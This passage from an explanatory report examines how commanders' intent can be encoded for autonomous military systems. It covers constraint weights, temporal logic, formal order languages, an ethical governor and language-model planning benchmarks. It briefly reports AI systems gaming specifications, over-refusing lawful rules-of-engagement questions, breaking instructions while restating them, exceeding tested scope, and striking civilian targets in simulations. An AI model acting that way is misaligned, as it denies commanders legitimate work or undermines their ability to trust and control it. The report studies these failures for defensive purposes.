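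Strict priority can also lead to absurd choices. If a fourth route took 50 minutes and had an exposure of 1.9, the software would choose it, adding three minutes of delay to save six seconds in view. A programmer can prevent this by treating all routes within a set margin of the lowest exposure, such as half a minute, as equal and then choosing the fastest, but someone has to justify that margin too.

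Weights depend on units, so if a programmer starts measuring exposure in seconds and leaves w at 1, the scores become 579 for A, 341 for B and 167 for C. The vehicle now takes C, although nobody has changed the order. A weighted score also rules out some reasonable choices whatever the weight. With exposure back in minutes, a route D that takes 45 minutes, 4 of them in view, would beat B only when w is above 4 and C only when w is below 1, so it would never have the lowest score. But D is the route a commander would want after asking for the fastest one with no more than 4 minutes in view. To get it, the programmer has to make the exposure limit a hard constraint and minimise time.

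If exposure is only given a weight, the vehicle can always accept more exposure in exchange for enough time saved. A hard constraint prevents this, but it rules out small violations as well as large ones. If every open route takes at least 51 minutes, a vehicle with a strict 50-minute limit has no acceptable plan, though the surgeons might still save the soldier. Developers can let the vehicle relax some limits, such as the time limit, in a stated order. They should not include the ban on entering the minefield or any legal prohibition among those limits.

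Few commanders could give a value for w, but they can more easily choose between examples. If a commander prefers B to A, w must be above 0.5, and if they also prefer B to C, it must be below 2. The vehicle in the story already has a console for exploring trade-offs, such as how speed affects the risk of detection. The console could present a few invented pairs before departure to narrow the range for w. The answers could still mislead if the examples leave out something that matters later, such as the soldier's condition.

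### Looking for conflicts

Even sensible rules can conflict. The vehicle must report immediately if its exposure rises, but the radio transmission may let an enemy locate it, making the exposure worse. A commander might decide that the vehicle should report only once it is under cover, or send a burst too short to locate easily.

One way to find such conflicts is to list the conditions that change what the vehicle should do and check every combination. If the route can be open or blocked, the radio working or not, and the soldier stable or getting worse, there are 2³ = 8 cases. With 20 such conditions there are about a million, but a computer can still search them for cases where two rules require incompatible actions or no plan meets every hard constraint. The commander then needs to see only the cases that require a decision.

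"Notify me" doesn't specify whether the vehicle should wait for an answer, which matters most when the route is blocked and the radio has failed. Hepworth and colleagues seem to have meant the vehicle to wait, since they call the 5% threshold its "delegation limit" and describe its detour as "originally unapproved". But a programmer who saw only the order could reasonably build a vehicle that sends the message and drives on.

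Waiting would use up time the vehicle needs for the journey. If it waits more than three minutes, it is certain to miss the 50-minute limit on C. If it waits more than one minute, even B will take longer than 42 minutes in total, so B will need a report too. A clearer order would be to send the recommendation, wait under cover for up to two minutes, and take B if no answer comes. The commander might prefer C as the default, but the vehicle needs a default before it leaves.

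Listing cases works only for conditions that somebody thought to include, and other wounded soldiers along the route may not be among them.

### Stating it back and recording the approval

Hepworth and colleagues' vehicle gave the commander a backbrief that confirmed the mission, the chosen route and the main constraints. This would catch a misheard route number but not a misunderstanding of "notify me", because a vehicle can repeat the phrase correctly whichever way its programmers understood it.

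A more useful backbrief shows what the vehicle would do in particular cases. The console might show that, with the track blocked and no radio link, the vehicle would take C without waiting for approval and arrive after 47 minutes. The commander can see at once whether that is acceptable. The commander can't review a million cases while a wounded soldier waits, so the software should pick the few in which different readings of the order lead to different actions.

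The backbrief also has to come from the settings that control the vehicle. The commander in the story speaks in ordinary language, so a program, possibly a language model that makes errors, has to translate the words into settings. If that program writes the backbrief by rephrasing the commander's sentences, the backbrief can be perfect even when the route planner has the wrong weight.

Once the commander accepts the settings, the unit should store them with the original words, the software version, the approver's name and the time the approval expires. It should also record the reasons for the settings. If the record explains that the 50-minute limit came from a medic's estimate for a stable patient, an officer who takes over can tell when the limit no longer applies. In *Improving Shared Understanding in Multilevel Planning*, Dorneich, Mott and colleagues (2009) describe a planning model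 that can represent assumptions, constraints and the human reasons behind decisions, as well as tasks and resources. They evaluated it in a military planning exercise in September 2008.

Later changes need their own entries in the record. In the story, the commander approved the detour after the vehicle had started it, so the record should show both times. Otherwise an investigator might conclude that the vehicle had permission from the start. Hepworth and colleagues also describe Devitt's proposal for advance control directives, in which people define bounded actions for an autonomous system across a range of scenarios before deployment.

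### Formal languages for orders

Staffs have usually sent orders between headquarters as ordinary prose, even when they sent their other information as data. Pullen and his co-authors saw this as an obstacle to automation because intent and orders were the most important and most ambiguous information in the network. They presented Battle Management Language (BML) as the solution, a formal language in which people write orders and reports in a fixed structure that software can read.

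The structure starts from five questions that soldiers already use: who does what, where, when and why. Tolk and colleagues show that these aren't precise enough for a machine. "Where" could mean where a unit is or where it should act, which for artillery may be several miles apart. "What" also depends on who receives the order. A company can work out how to secure a village, but a robot that can't plan needs the task broken into separate movements.

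In *Formalizing command intent through development of a command and control grammar*, Hieb and Schade (2007) wanted a language that was unambiguous but could still express a commander's goals. They argued that a shared database format couldn't do this and proposed a formal grammar, drawing on the linguistic theory Lexical Functional Grammar. Two of the theory's principles, completeness and coherence, are easy to apply to orders. Completeness requires every element that the verb needs, so an evacuation order with no destination would fail. Coherence rules out elements that don't belong to the verb, such as an enemy unit to destroy in an evacuation order. Software can reject orders with either kind of mistake before anyone acts on them.

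If the "why" field of a correct sentence contains only the word "surgery", the vehicle can display the reason but can't plan with it. Gustavsson (2009), in *An Operational Decision Support Model using BML*, connects the parts of an intent in a chain. A decision-maker perceives an initial state and produces an order, the order describes actions, the actions cause effects, and the effects produce the end state. For the evacuation, the action is driving along the marked track, the effect is moving the soldier unseen, and the end state is the soldier's arrival in surgery. When the tree blocks the track, the software can discard the action and look for another with the same effect. But somebody has to tell it which actions cause which effects, and with what probability. In *The Operations Intent and Effects Model*, Gustavsson and Hieb later proposed using the model to automate more of command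 and control.

Engineers have shown that computers can exchange orders written in languages designed for the purpose. In 2007, a NATO group used an early version of Battle Management Language (BML) to connect Dutch, Norwegian and American command systems to simulations. The Simulation Interoperability Standards Organization has since combined BML with a format for setting up simulated scenarios in a standard called C2SIM. Such demonstrations show that a simulated company can receive an order from another country's headquarters, but they don't test whether the company would do what the commander wanted once the plan failed.

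The main objection is that a language can't dictate how the receiving system carries out an order. Two simulations might accept the same instruction to occupy a hill, but one puts its tanks on the crest and the other keeps them behind it. Tolk and colleagues accept this and advise analysts to judge what the receiving system does, not just the messages it gets. They also recommend attaching a table of responses that gives the next action for each combination of current activity and new event. For instance, a gun crew that is answering one call for fire when a second arrives would check which has priority. The table narrows the differences between systems but covers only the events listed in it. Rules of engagement need the same care, since the sender can't assume that the receiving system has the same ones.

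### Mission ontologies

A grammar can check the form of an order, but it doesn't define the words. The commanders in Shattuck's experiment who disagreed about "delay" could both have used it in a grammatically correct sentence. Definitions can come from an ontology, which is a formal list of the kinds of things in some area, with their properties and relations, from which software can draw conclusions. If the ontology defines "delay" as slowing an enemy without holding ground at all costs, every system that uses it works from that definition, but a commander who means something else still has to notice the difference.

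Don Brutzman and his colleagues at the US Naval Postgraduate School have applied this approach to robots at sea. They divide a mission into goals, such as searching an area or returning to a ship. Each goal ends in success, failure or an exception, and the plan states which goal comes next in each case. An exception occurs when the robot would have to break a constraint. An ontology lets software check the mission for contradictions before launch. People can also follow the plan without reading the control program.

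Because each goal has only three outcomes, the number of paths stays manageable. A mission with five goals in sequence has at most 3⁵ = 243 paths, and testers can examine them all. The evacuation might have separate goals for loading the soldier, driving to the hospital and handing the soldier over. If "drive to the hospital" ended in an exception, the next goal might be to ask for permission, and that goal would need a next step in case nobody answered. By filling in the plan, the designer would discover that the commander's order lacked this instruction.

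Even if the plan's logic is complete, the robot can misjudge which outcome has occurred. A robot looking for a sailor who has fallen overboard may mistake a floating jacket for the sailor, record a success and go home. Engineers can test recognition separately, as they would test a sensor, and it helps to know exactly which judgements the plan depends on. This works well for a search with clear goals, but less well for tasks such as discouraging an enemy patrol, where even a human officer may not know whether the robot has succeeded.

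Hepworth and colleagues suggest a different ontology, Onto4MAT, for encoding a real version of their evacuation. In their scheme, mission command would settle who decides what and with what accountability, and the ontology would represent those decisions, along with roles, effects, constraints and justifications. They haven't shown it working on the evacuation.

### Temporal logic

Many military instructions concern the order in which things happen. Temporal logic adds operators such as "always", "eventually" and "until" to ordinary logic, so that engineers can state these instructions exactly. The vehicle must eventually reach the hospital and must always stay out of the minefield. The two readings of "notify me" become different formulas:

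always (expected time above 42 → report within one minute)

no deviation above 42 minutes until approval

The first lets the vehicle drive on, while the second makes it wait. The usual "until" also requires the approval to arrive eventually, which the vehicle can't guarantee if the radio has failed. A weaker version allows the vehicle to wait forever without breaking the rule. But if every way round takes more than 42 minutes, it will miss the 50-minute limit. Before departure, a program can detect that no plan satisfies all the rules when the route is blocked and the link is down.

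Some versions of the logic also measure the margin by which a plan meets a rule. Route B meets the time limit with nine minutes to spare, and Route C with three. The margin is useful when the estimates are uncertain, because a small error could make C late but probably not B.

Engineers can use temporal logic to check an existing plan or to generate a controller from formulas written in that logic. In 2009, Hadas Kress-Gazit, Georgios Fainekos and George Pappas demonstrated the second approach with simulated robots that reacted to events while they moved. The resulting controller is guaranteed to follow the formulas as long as its surroundings behave as the engineers assumed. If no controller can follow them under those assumptions, the software reports this, which may reveal a conflict or a missing assumption.

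An enemy has no reason to respect the engineers' assumptions, and a proof can't make a sensor correct. A vehicle whose map has the minefield in the wrong place can follow the rule and still drive over a mine. Supporters can reply that a proof removes one source of error and forces engineers to write down their assumptions, so a runtime monitor can check some of them. Officers may also find the formulas hard to read. Software can offer sentence patterns with blanks to fill in, but this helps only with instructions that fit a pattern. The computation can become impractical for long formulas, so engineers often use only simpler kinds.

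### Optimisation and learning

Once the limits and objectives have numbers, a planner can use constrained optimisation to search for the best action, such as the least exposed route that takes no more than 50 minutes. The method is well established in route planning and scheduling, where software can compare far more plans than a staff could. Its weakness is specification gaming, as with the convoy truck that drove in circles. Planners can reduce the risk by letting the commander choose from several good plans that differ from each other.

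In reinforcement learning, software learns how to act through repeated trials, usually in simulation. This is useful when nobody can write down how an action will turn out, such as how a vehicle will slide on wet clay. Joshua Achiam and colleagues showed in 2017 that simulated robots could learn to move while keeping a separate quantity close to a set limit. But the limit applied to the average, and a commander may mean a limit that holds on every mission. Suppose a vehicle's average time in view must stay below 5 minutes per mission. A vehicle that spends 2 minutes in view on 90 missions and 30 minutes on another ten averages 4.8 minutes, so it meets the limit despite being in view for far longer than 5 minutes on ten missions.

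Developers can add a "shield", a separate program that checks each action during training and use and replaces any that would break a rule. Like the backup controller in runtime assurance, it can enforce only limits that software can measure.

### Delegation by named plays

A coach in American football can call a play by name because the team has already practised it. The human-automation researchers Christopher Miller and Raja Parasuraman proposed that operators delegate to machines in a similar way. For the evacuation, the commander might select "covered evacuation", enter the destination and time limit, and change the default route if necessary. The developers would already have decided what the vehicle does when the track is blocked or the radio fails. Much of the translation from intent to constraints would then happen months earlier, when people have time to agree on what "notify" means.

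Parasuraman, Miller and colleagues tested flexible delegation in 2005 with RoboFlag, a simulated game in which one person supervises a team of robots. People generally performed better when they could combine automated plays with manual control than when they had less choice. This is evidence that flexible delegation can help an operator, but the game had clear rules and a clear winner. The evidence is weaker for a battlefield, where the robots may misread the situation and there is no agreed measure of success.

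The enemy may create a situation that no play covers. The commander can then adapt an existing play or give more detailed instructions, which is why Miller and Parasuraman wanted operators to be able to delegate at different levels of detail. Either option takes time and attention that the commander may not have. A limited set of plays is much easier to test than a planner that can invent any sequence of actions, because testers can try each play throughout its operational design domain. However, a commander can still combine two tested plays in a way that nobody has tried.

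### The ethical governor

The consequences of a bad translation are most serious when the action is an attack. Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, proposed an "ethical governor" for armed robots in work that he published as a book in 2009. It is a separate component between the program that proposes an attack and the weapon that would carry it out. Its constraints come from the law of war and the rules of engagement. It allows an attack only under this condition:

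attack allowed = no prohibition applies and at least one order requires it

The second half means that the governor blocks the weapon unless an order requires the attack, even if the target is lawful. When an attack passes, another part of the software looks for a weapon and a way of using it that would do less harm to people and property nearby.

Arkin's team tried the governor in a simulation inspired by a 2006 incident in Afghanistan, in which American forces used a drone's camera to watch a group of suspected Taliban fighters at a cemetery and did not attack. The simulated robot also held its fire, because one of its constraints prohibited attacks on such places. The test showed that the program could apply a rule to a situation the researchers had described to it. A robot in the field would first have to recognise the cemetery and the fighters itself.

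Critics therefore object that a governor's decisions are only as reliable as the information it receives. If the vision system labels a farmer's shovel as a rifle, the governor may find no prohibition and approve the attack. Suppose the system mistakes 2% of civilians for fighters, and the robot observes 1,000 civilians in an area where it has orders to attack fighters. The governor would treat about 20 of them as possible targets. Some rules are also hard to reduce to a label. To judge whether expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the military advantage, somebody has to estimate both and compare them without an agreed scale.

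Arkin responds by limiting such robots to narrow situations and making holding fire the default. Developers can require very high confidence before the governor classifies somebody as a fighter, which would put fewer civilians at risk but cause the robot to miss more real fighters. His design lets a human operator override the governor after a warning about the rule involved, and it records who took responsibility. However, an enemy who learns the rules can shelter in cemeteries, as some already do when fighting soldiers who obey the law.

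## Can language models work from intent stated in plain words?

Formulas, weights and named plays all require somebody to turn the commander's sentences into a form that software can use. A language model, the kind of program behind chatbots, accepts the sentences as they are. Developers can have the model translate them into formal constraints that a separate planner enforces, or have it write the plan or advise the staff directly.

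Mistakes are easier to catch when a model translates an order into a formula than when it plans a route directly. For example, the evacuation vehicle's order to notify the commander of a long detour doesn't specify whether the vehicle must wait for an answer. The formula has to settle this either way, so an officer can check it before the vehicle leaves, and the corrected formula then governs every route the planner considers. A model that plans directly produces only a route. If the route includes a detour without a pause, nobody can tell whether the model interpreted the order as not requiring one or overlooked the order, and it may treat the next detour differently. The staff can ask the model for its interpretation, but nothing forces the plan to follow the answer.

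Direct planning also has an advantage. A formula contains only what somebody put into it, but a model trained on human writing may supply some of what the commander left unsaid, such as keeping a wounded passenger off rough ground. In the design proposed in *Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System*, text analysis would extract the stated tasks and the intent of the commanders one and two levels up, since the written order normally contains both. Tasks that the order only implies are harder to identify because they depend on the commander's own judgement.

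### Translating orders into logic

*Verifiable Natural Language to Linear Temporal Logic Translation* (2025) found near-perfect scores on existing benchmarks, but those benchmarks tested only whether a system got the logical form right, not whether it could connect the terms to a new setting. A system could translate "always avoid A" correctly and still send a vehicle into the field it should avoid, because it had matched A to the wrong field on the map.

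Scores fall sharply when the test includes the setting. The translation system in *NeuroNL2LTL* (2026) produced well-formed formulas 93.7% of the time, and 86.2% of its outputs also passed automatic checks that the formula was satisfiable and not trivial. Only 27.8% had the right meaning, so at least two-thirds of the outputs that passed the checks were wrong. General-purpose models got the meaning right at most 15.4% of the time, but they dated from 2024, and newer ones may do better.

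Results also vary greatly between requirements. In *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (2026), six models each translated 15 requirements five times. About 75% of first attempts were correct, but the rate ranged from 100% for two requirements to 17% for the hardest. Extra attempts helped with most requirements. On the hardest, four of the six models failed all five times, so voting among their attempts would not have produced a correct translation.

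*End-to-End Abstraction-Based Control with LLM-Enhanced NL-to-LTL Translation* (2026) links failure to the complexity of the formula, such as how deeply its time conditions are nested. The length of the English sentence predicted failure less consistently. "Hold the bridge until relieved unless the enemy crosses upstream" has only ten words but combines a task, an end condition and an exception.

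*As You Wish* (2026), a project on farm robots, shows how to look for misreadings of a plain-language request. One model writes the robot's mission, and a second translates the farmer's request into a formula in temporal logic. The system then produces example runs that satisfy the formula, and an arbiter judges whether they match the request. If they don't, the second model translates the request again. The arbiter can be a person, who can judge the runs without reading logic, or another model, which is faster but may repeat the original misreading. Once the arbiter approves the formula, a model checker, which is software that searches a plan's possible paths for violations, tests the mission against it before the robot starts.

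Sometimes a language model translates an order faithfully, but the machine can't carry it out. *Reachability-based Temporal Logic Verification for Reliable LLM-guided Human-Autonomy Teaming* (2026) describes a system that finds the infeasible parts of a translated command and asks the operator to change them. This check can't detect a wrong translation that the machine can carry out.

### Planning directly from the text

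The best-documented early planner is COA-GPT, from the US Army Research Laboratory. Goecks and Waytowich (2024) gave GPT-4 Turbo a mission objective, a description of the terrain, a list of units and short extracts from doctrine. In a modified version of the video game StarCraft II, 16 friendly units had to cross a river by its bridges, destroy 17 enemy units and seize an objective on the far side. The model gave each friendly unit one order, which the unit followed until the battle ended.

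For each version of the system, Goecks and Waytowich generated five plans and simulated each one ten times. In some versions, a human also gave the model feedback, first telling it to send both aviation units against the enemy's aviation, and then to send the scouts to one bridge and split most of the other units between two enemy artillery positions. The best version scored 3.4% less on average than a human expert, who controlled the units continuously through 15 games. The model wrote its plans in seconds, whereas a rival method needed 112,000 simulated battles to train. But its plans lost more friendly units than the other methods, perhaps because the units couldn't receive new orders during the battle.

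Goecks and Waytowich conclude that the plans matched the commander's intent, but their score is a poor measure of that. It rewarded crossing bridges and destroying enemy units, and penalised retreats and losses. As they describe it, the score gave no points for seizing the objective, which was the purpose of the operation. The feedback consisted of specific tactical instructions, so the improvement partly reflects the skill of whoever wrote them. Because the game is mostly deterministic, 50 simulations of five plans provide little more evidence than one simulation of each.

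A later planner, described in *IFPV* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2026), used separate agents to propose routes, estimate their prospects and coordinate the aircraft. A rule-based validator returned faulty plans for repair. The resulting plans destroyed the main target in 61% of simulations, compared with 49.3% for plans from Gemini 3.1 Pro, the next best.

Such percentages depend heavily on the simulated enemy. In the easier scenario, plans from another model, Qwen3-Max-Thinking, succeeded 67% of the time against an opponent run by a general language model but only 4% of the time against one trained to predict aircraft movements. Huang and colleagues define success as destroying the target, so a plan could count as successful even if it ignored the commander's reason for attacking.

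### Building intent into the search for options

Some researchers want intent to limit the options before a planner compares them. *Constraints-of-Thought* (Alrashedy, Srihari and colleagues, 2025), which the US Navy partly funded, tries this in the board game Risk. A model splits a player's written strategy into pairs. Each pair contains an intent, such as reinforcing a border to deter an enemy, and a constraint that software can check, such as placing five troops on a particular territory. A search program then considers only moves that meet the constraint.

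The test used 1,053 strategies for which people had also placed the troops. The score measures how far the program's placement is from the human one, so a lower score is better.

| Model | Direct prompt | Constraints without search | Search without constraints | Search limited by constraints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.58 | 0.61 | 0.79 | **0.54** |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.76 | **0.51** |
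| DeepSeek R1 | 0.76 | 0.77 | 1.01 | **0.59** |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.61 | 0.64 | 0.93 | **0.59** |

Writing the constraints down helped only when a search enforced them, and searching without constraints moved the placements further from the human ones. Combining the two worked best with every model, though its lead over a direct prompt was small for GPT-5.2. It also mattered when the constraints were applied. On 100 examples, applying them during the search gave a score of 0.75, compared with 0.86 when the program filtered finished options. A wrong constraint can remove good moves before anyone sees them, and Alrashedy and colleagues list this among their failures.

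Eighteen people also played with the system. They rated it higher for trust and alignment when it followed their strategy than when it pursued only victory or deliberately worked against them. This suggests that people notice when a system serves another aim, but it doesn't show that the constraints made the system more faithful.

*Synthesized Command & Control*, a May 2026 opinion article by Annett and Giordano in Breaking Defense, proposes something similar for military AI in general. They argue that a human who approves only the final strike comes in too late, because software has already positioned the forces and ranked the targets. They also argue that approving every earlier step would lose the speed that makes AI attractive. Their model, SYNTHComm, would build the commander's authority into the software as constraints and weights.

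SYNTHComm treats a system's behaviour as a spectrum of frequencies. Slow components represent lasting things such as the commander's intent and policy, and fast ones represent reactions to local events. A weighting function W(f) strengthens or weakens each component of the system's activity A(f) to produce its actual behaviour S(f). If W works like an ordinary filter, this means

S(f) = W(f) × A(f)

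Annett and Giordano report no experiment or simulation, and they don't explain how to measure a system's spectrum. They define S(f) as the resulting behaviour in the text but as supervisory constraints in the figure caption. It is also unclear how a prohibition would fit. A strike on a hospital is a single event, and a filter that weakens the tendency to attack hospitals by 90% still leaves 10% of it. They plan to add fuzzy logic, in which a condition can be partly true, but that suits priorities better than prohibitions. Their complaint about late approval doesn't depend on the mathematics, however, and the Risk results give it some support, since limits worked better there when they applied early.

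### Tests against the law of war and rules of engagement

The US manual for operational tests excludes generative AI, so much of the public evidence on whether models follow the rules comes from universities. *ARMOR 2025* (Johns, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested commercial and open models on 519 multiple-choice questions based on the law of war, rules of engagement and US military ethics regulations. Average scores ranged from 81.1% to 95.4%. One question describes an attack expected to kill 15 civilians. The correct answer is that the attack may proceed only if the harm is not excessive compared with the military advantage and the force takes feasible precautions. A model can choose that answer without being able to judge whether 15 deaths would be excessive.

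Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *WARBENCH*, asked nine models to make decisions in 136 scenarios drawn from real conflicts since 1945, with the names removed. Experts in military law wrote checklists, and three language models used them to score the answers. Claude Opus 4.6 complied with the law in 92.0% of cases where a legal constraint applied, GPT-5.4 Pro in 88.5% and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 85.0%. Three small models that can run on a laptop complied in between 31.0% and 38.5%. Compressing the weakest of them to save memory cut its score from 31.0% to 7.5%. This matters to forces that expect to lose their radio links and want the model on board the vehicle.

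Even the best score leaves many violations. If a plan raises five independent legal questions and a model has a 92% chance of complying on each, its chance of complying on all five is 0.92⁵, or about 66%. The scores may also be too high, because Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.2 served as judges as well as being tested. Li and colleagues found that models that identified the relevant constraint more often also complied more often, and concluded that most violations came from failing to notice it. If they are right, stating the constraint explicitly should reduce violations.

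Longer simulations expose problems that single questions miss. In *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, Drinkall (2025) ran 90 simulated crises of 14 turns each. In each crisis, one model played all six countries, choosing up to three actions per country each turn from a list that ran from diplomacy to bombing a hospital. Gemini-2.5 attacked at least one civilian target in 16.7% of its simulations, GPT-4o in about a third and LLaMA-3.1 in 66.7%. LLaMA-3.1 averaged 3.47 such attacks per simulation, which is less than 2% of the 252 possible actions, but most of its simulations still included at least one. Estimated civilian deaths per strike on civilian or dual-use targets also rose, from 16.5 in early turns to 27.7 in late ones.

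These models are now old, and a real targeting system could exclude hospitals from its list. Still, GPT-4o shared the top score of 95.4% on the multiple-choice test. The two studies are too different for a strict comparison, but a force that relied on that test would have had little warning of the attacks.

### Where instructions in words fail

One objection is that a model's behaviour depends on how a rule is worded. In *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026) tested twelve models as purchasing assistants for companies and found that putting a rule in the prompt did not ensure compliance. Stating the penalty could even encourage violations, because the models then weighed the penalty against the benefit of breaking the rule instead of treating the rule as an obligation. Particular words can also make a model refuse lawful work. Johns and colleagues found that some models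 declined questions about when a unit may fire, apparently because terms such as "engage" triggered their safety filters. A headquarters could look for such effects by writing the same order in five ways and comparing the plans the model produces.

A model may also restate an order correctly and then act against it. *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked* (2026) describes a civilian trial of an agent that helped people to reflect. The agent averaged 2.3 sentences per reply when limited to two, and 3.8 when given a vaguer instruction to avoid long responses. It was also told not to be overly agreeable, yet it validated what people said in roughly a third of its turns. Commanders give many instructions of the vaguer kind, such as to attack boldly without taking needless risks. As with the evacuation vehicle's backbrief, a commander could not learn the model's plan from hearing it repeat the phrase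 correctly.

A scope stated in words may fail for the same reasons. Probasco, Burtell and colleagues (2024), in *Not Oracles of the Battlefield*, worry that a chat interface encourages operators to think of the tool as a human companion and to use it for tasks that developers haven't tested. The model may also go beyond the tested tasks on its own, so developers who want a tool only to plan supply routes should disconnect it from the weapons network as well as write the limit in its prompt.

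### Formats, checkers and confirmation

Supporters of language models can reply that a sound design doesn't depend on the model following instructions. One safeguard is a narrow output format. In *Generalized Intelligence for Tactical Decision-Making* (2025), a model assigns interceptors to incoming targets and returns only a list of numbers. Software removes stray characters and confirms that every number is within the permitted range. This blocks an attack on anything outside the target list, but it can't detect a poor choice among the listed targets.

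People make format errors too. COA-GPT's prompt permits two commands, but the sample plan in the same prompt contains a third, which a simple check would have rejected. The format should also let the model answer "no acceptable plan" or ask the commander a question. Otherwise, the model has to return a plan even when every available plan breaks an order.

Independent checkers, such as Huang and colleagues' validator or the farm robot's model checker, can also test the content, but they help only if they don't share the model's mistakes. If two translators each get an order wrong 25% of the time and their errors are independent, both will be wrong about 6% of the time. But the errors clearly aren't independent when four out of six models fail on the same requirement at every attempt. A checker that takes its prohibitions from a list written by legal staff is likely to catch more mistakes than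 a second model that reads the same sentence.

Human confirmation works best before the mission, when an officer can look at a few example runs and correct the settings behind them. This also answers Annett and Giordano's complaint, because the officer decides before the software has narrowed the options. Confirming every plan during an operation is harder, because a model can write plans much faster than officers can check them, and officers in a hurry may stop checking properly. A unit can test for this by occasionally inserting plans that break the order and recording how often officers approve them.

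## How do parameter settings change what a system does?

Two units can run the same model and get very different results, because each unit chooses where the system searches, how high a score must be to count and what happens when nobody answers. Some of these choices are mission parameters, while others stay the same between missions.

### What each parameter limits

| Parameter | What it limits | What it leaves open | Who usually sets it |
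|---|---|---|---|
| Area | Where the system may search or act | Effects that cross the boundary, such as blast | Staff |
| Duration | How long it may run | How much the scene changes in that time | Staff |
| Object classes | Which labels it may act on | Objects with the wrong label | Designers fix the list; staff choose from it |
| Confidence threshold | The lowest score that counts | Mistakes with high scores | Designers fix the range; staff choose the value |
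| Number of actions | How many nominations or attacks one mission allows | The harm from each one | Staff |
| Estimated harm to civilians | The highest estimate at which an action may go ahead | Errors in the estimate | A commander, before the mission |
| Human confirmation | Which steps wait for a person | How carefully that person checks | Designers fix the minimum; staff may add more |
| Default when no answer comes | What the system does after waiting | Whether anyone saw the question | Designers or staff |

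Several of these parameters also appear in diplomatic texts. For instance, the *Rolling Text* (2025) of the CCW GGE on LAWS, the UN expert group on autonomous weapons, lists limits on target types, duration, geographical scope and the number of engagements.

Designers should fix the parameters that no mission ought to change. *A Proposal for an Agentic AI Architecture to Support Multi-Domain Decision-Making* (2026) describes a design for Brazil's armed forces in which any recommendation that could affect weapons must pass a human-approval gate, and each software agent can reach only part of the data. If the gate is part of the architecture, a commander in a hurry can't remove it by changing a setting, but nobody in the field can quickly move it if the designers put it in the wrong place.

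Staff usually have hours to choose their settings and can ask lawyers and intelligence officers for advice, but they must work from a forecast. An operator can see the current situation but may be tired or under fire. It therefore makes sense to let the operator pause the system, shrink the area or end the mission immediately, but require someone else's agreement to extend the mission or widen the area. Some settings need stricter controls. The US Navy's Close-in Weapon System, a gun that defends ships, can fire autonomously. *AI for Military Decision-Making* (Probasco, Toner and colleagues, 2025) notes that crews enable this mode only under strict conditions and by a well-known protocol.

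Designers may be leaving more of these choices to staff. *Increasing Autonomy in Weapons Systems*, by Stop Killer Robots, which campaigns against autonomous weapons, describes older systems as mostly defensive, often stationary and limited to fixed target types. Newer ones can cover larger areas for longer and may let users change the target types. Staff who choose a new target type before each mission may have only an evening to check it, whereas an engineer could test a fixed type once.

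### One detector with four settings

Imagine a tool that scans drone images and nominates vehicles for an officer to review. The area contains M military and C civilian vehicles. The tool detects a share d of the military vehicles and wrongly flags a share f of the civilian ones, so on average

share of nominations that are correct = dM ÷ (dM + fC)

Suppose an area holds 10 military and 1,000 civilian vehicles, and the tool detects 95% of the military vehicles and wrongly flags 1% of the civilian ones. Despite these low error rates, it produces 9.5 correct nominations and 10 false ones, so only about 49% are correct. The false nominations outnumber the correct ones because there are so many civilian vehicles. At these error rates, this happens whenever there are more than 950 civilian vehicles for every 10 military ones.

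The staff could choose a smaller area with 8 military and 200 civilian vehicles, set a stricter threshold at which the tool detects 80% of military vehicles and flags 0.1% of civilian ones, or do both.

| Setting | Correct | False | Share correct | Military vehicles missed, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large area, looser threshold | 9.5 | 10 | 49% | 0.5 |
| Small area, looser threshold | 7.6 | 2 | 79% | 2.4 |
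| Large area, stricter threshold | 8 | 1 | 89% | 2 |
| Small area, stricter threshold | 6.4 | 0.2 | 97% | 3.6 |

All four rows use the same model. An officer might call it useless at the first setting but trust it too much at the last. The misses counted for the small area include the two military vehicles outside it, which the tool never examined. A headquarters that looks only at the share of correct nominations will prefer the last setting and may not notice that the tool missed more than a third of the enemy's vehicles.

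The better threshold depends on what happens to a nomination. In the large area, the system finds 1.5 more military vehicles with the looser threshold but makes 9 more false nominations, or six for each extra vehicle. That may be a good trade-off if a nomination only sends a second drone for a closer look and the missing vehicle could be a missile launcher, but it would be a very bad one if nominations went onto a target list after a quick glance.

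These figures are averages, so even with the stricter threshold the list often contains a civilian vehicle. If the mistakes are independent, the chance of at least one among 1,000 civilian vehicles is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. The 0.1% rate is also hard to establish by testing. If the system wrongly flagged one of 1,000 civilian vehicles in a test, the result would be compatible with a true rate as high as about 0.56%. At that rate, the third row would have 5.6 false nominations, and only 59% of its list would be correct.

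The share of nominations that are correct also changes when the people on the ground move. If the military vehicles leave overnight, the looser threshold still produces ten nominations, all of them false. A force can also improve the share without changing the software. SIPRI's *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, written with the International Committee of the Red Cross, separates controls on the weapon's parameters, such as target types, from controls on the environment of use. For example, closing a road might reduce civilian traffic in the large area from 1,000 vehicles to 200. The looser threshold would produce 9.5 correct nominations and 2 false ones, so 83% would be correct. The tool would miss no more military vehicles than before.

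### What a confidence score leaves open

Staff who set a threshold of 0.9 can assume that each nomination is at least 90% likely to be right only if the scores match real frequencies in the area where they use the tool. Suppose the developers tested it on equal numbers of military and civilian vehicles, and nine out of ten vehicles with a score of 0.9 were military. In the large area, civilian vehicles outnumber military ones by 100 to 1, which reduces the odds that a vehicle with this score is military from 9:1 to 9:100, or a probability of about 8%. The military share of the whole list can be much higher, because many military vehicles score well above the threshold.

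A high score for one activity doesn't rule out another. *Ethical Considerations for the Military Use of Artificial Intelligence in Visual Reconnaissance* (2025) describes a fictional officer guarding a camp with an AI tool that analyses movement outside it. The tool gives similar scores to "playing" and "running" for the same group of people, and a lower but still plausible score to "digging". The people turn out to be children playing. If the staff had set an alert for digging with a low threshold, the children would have triggered it. A second setting could require a minimum gap between the highest score and the next one, and the tool would report the activity as unclear if the gap were smaller.

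According to Perry World House's *AI on the Frontline*, NATO officials have acknowledged that member states apply different confidence thresholds and operational rules. If two allies process the same image, one with a threshold of 0.8 and the other with 0.9, a vehicle that scores 0.85 will appear only on the first ally's map. An officer who compares the maps could mistake this for a disagreement between two sources. Showing the score and the threshold beside each symbol would prevent that mistake.

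### How settings affect each other

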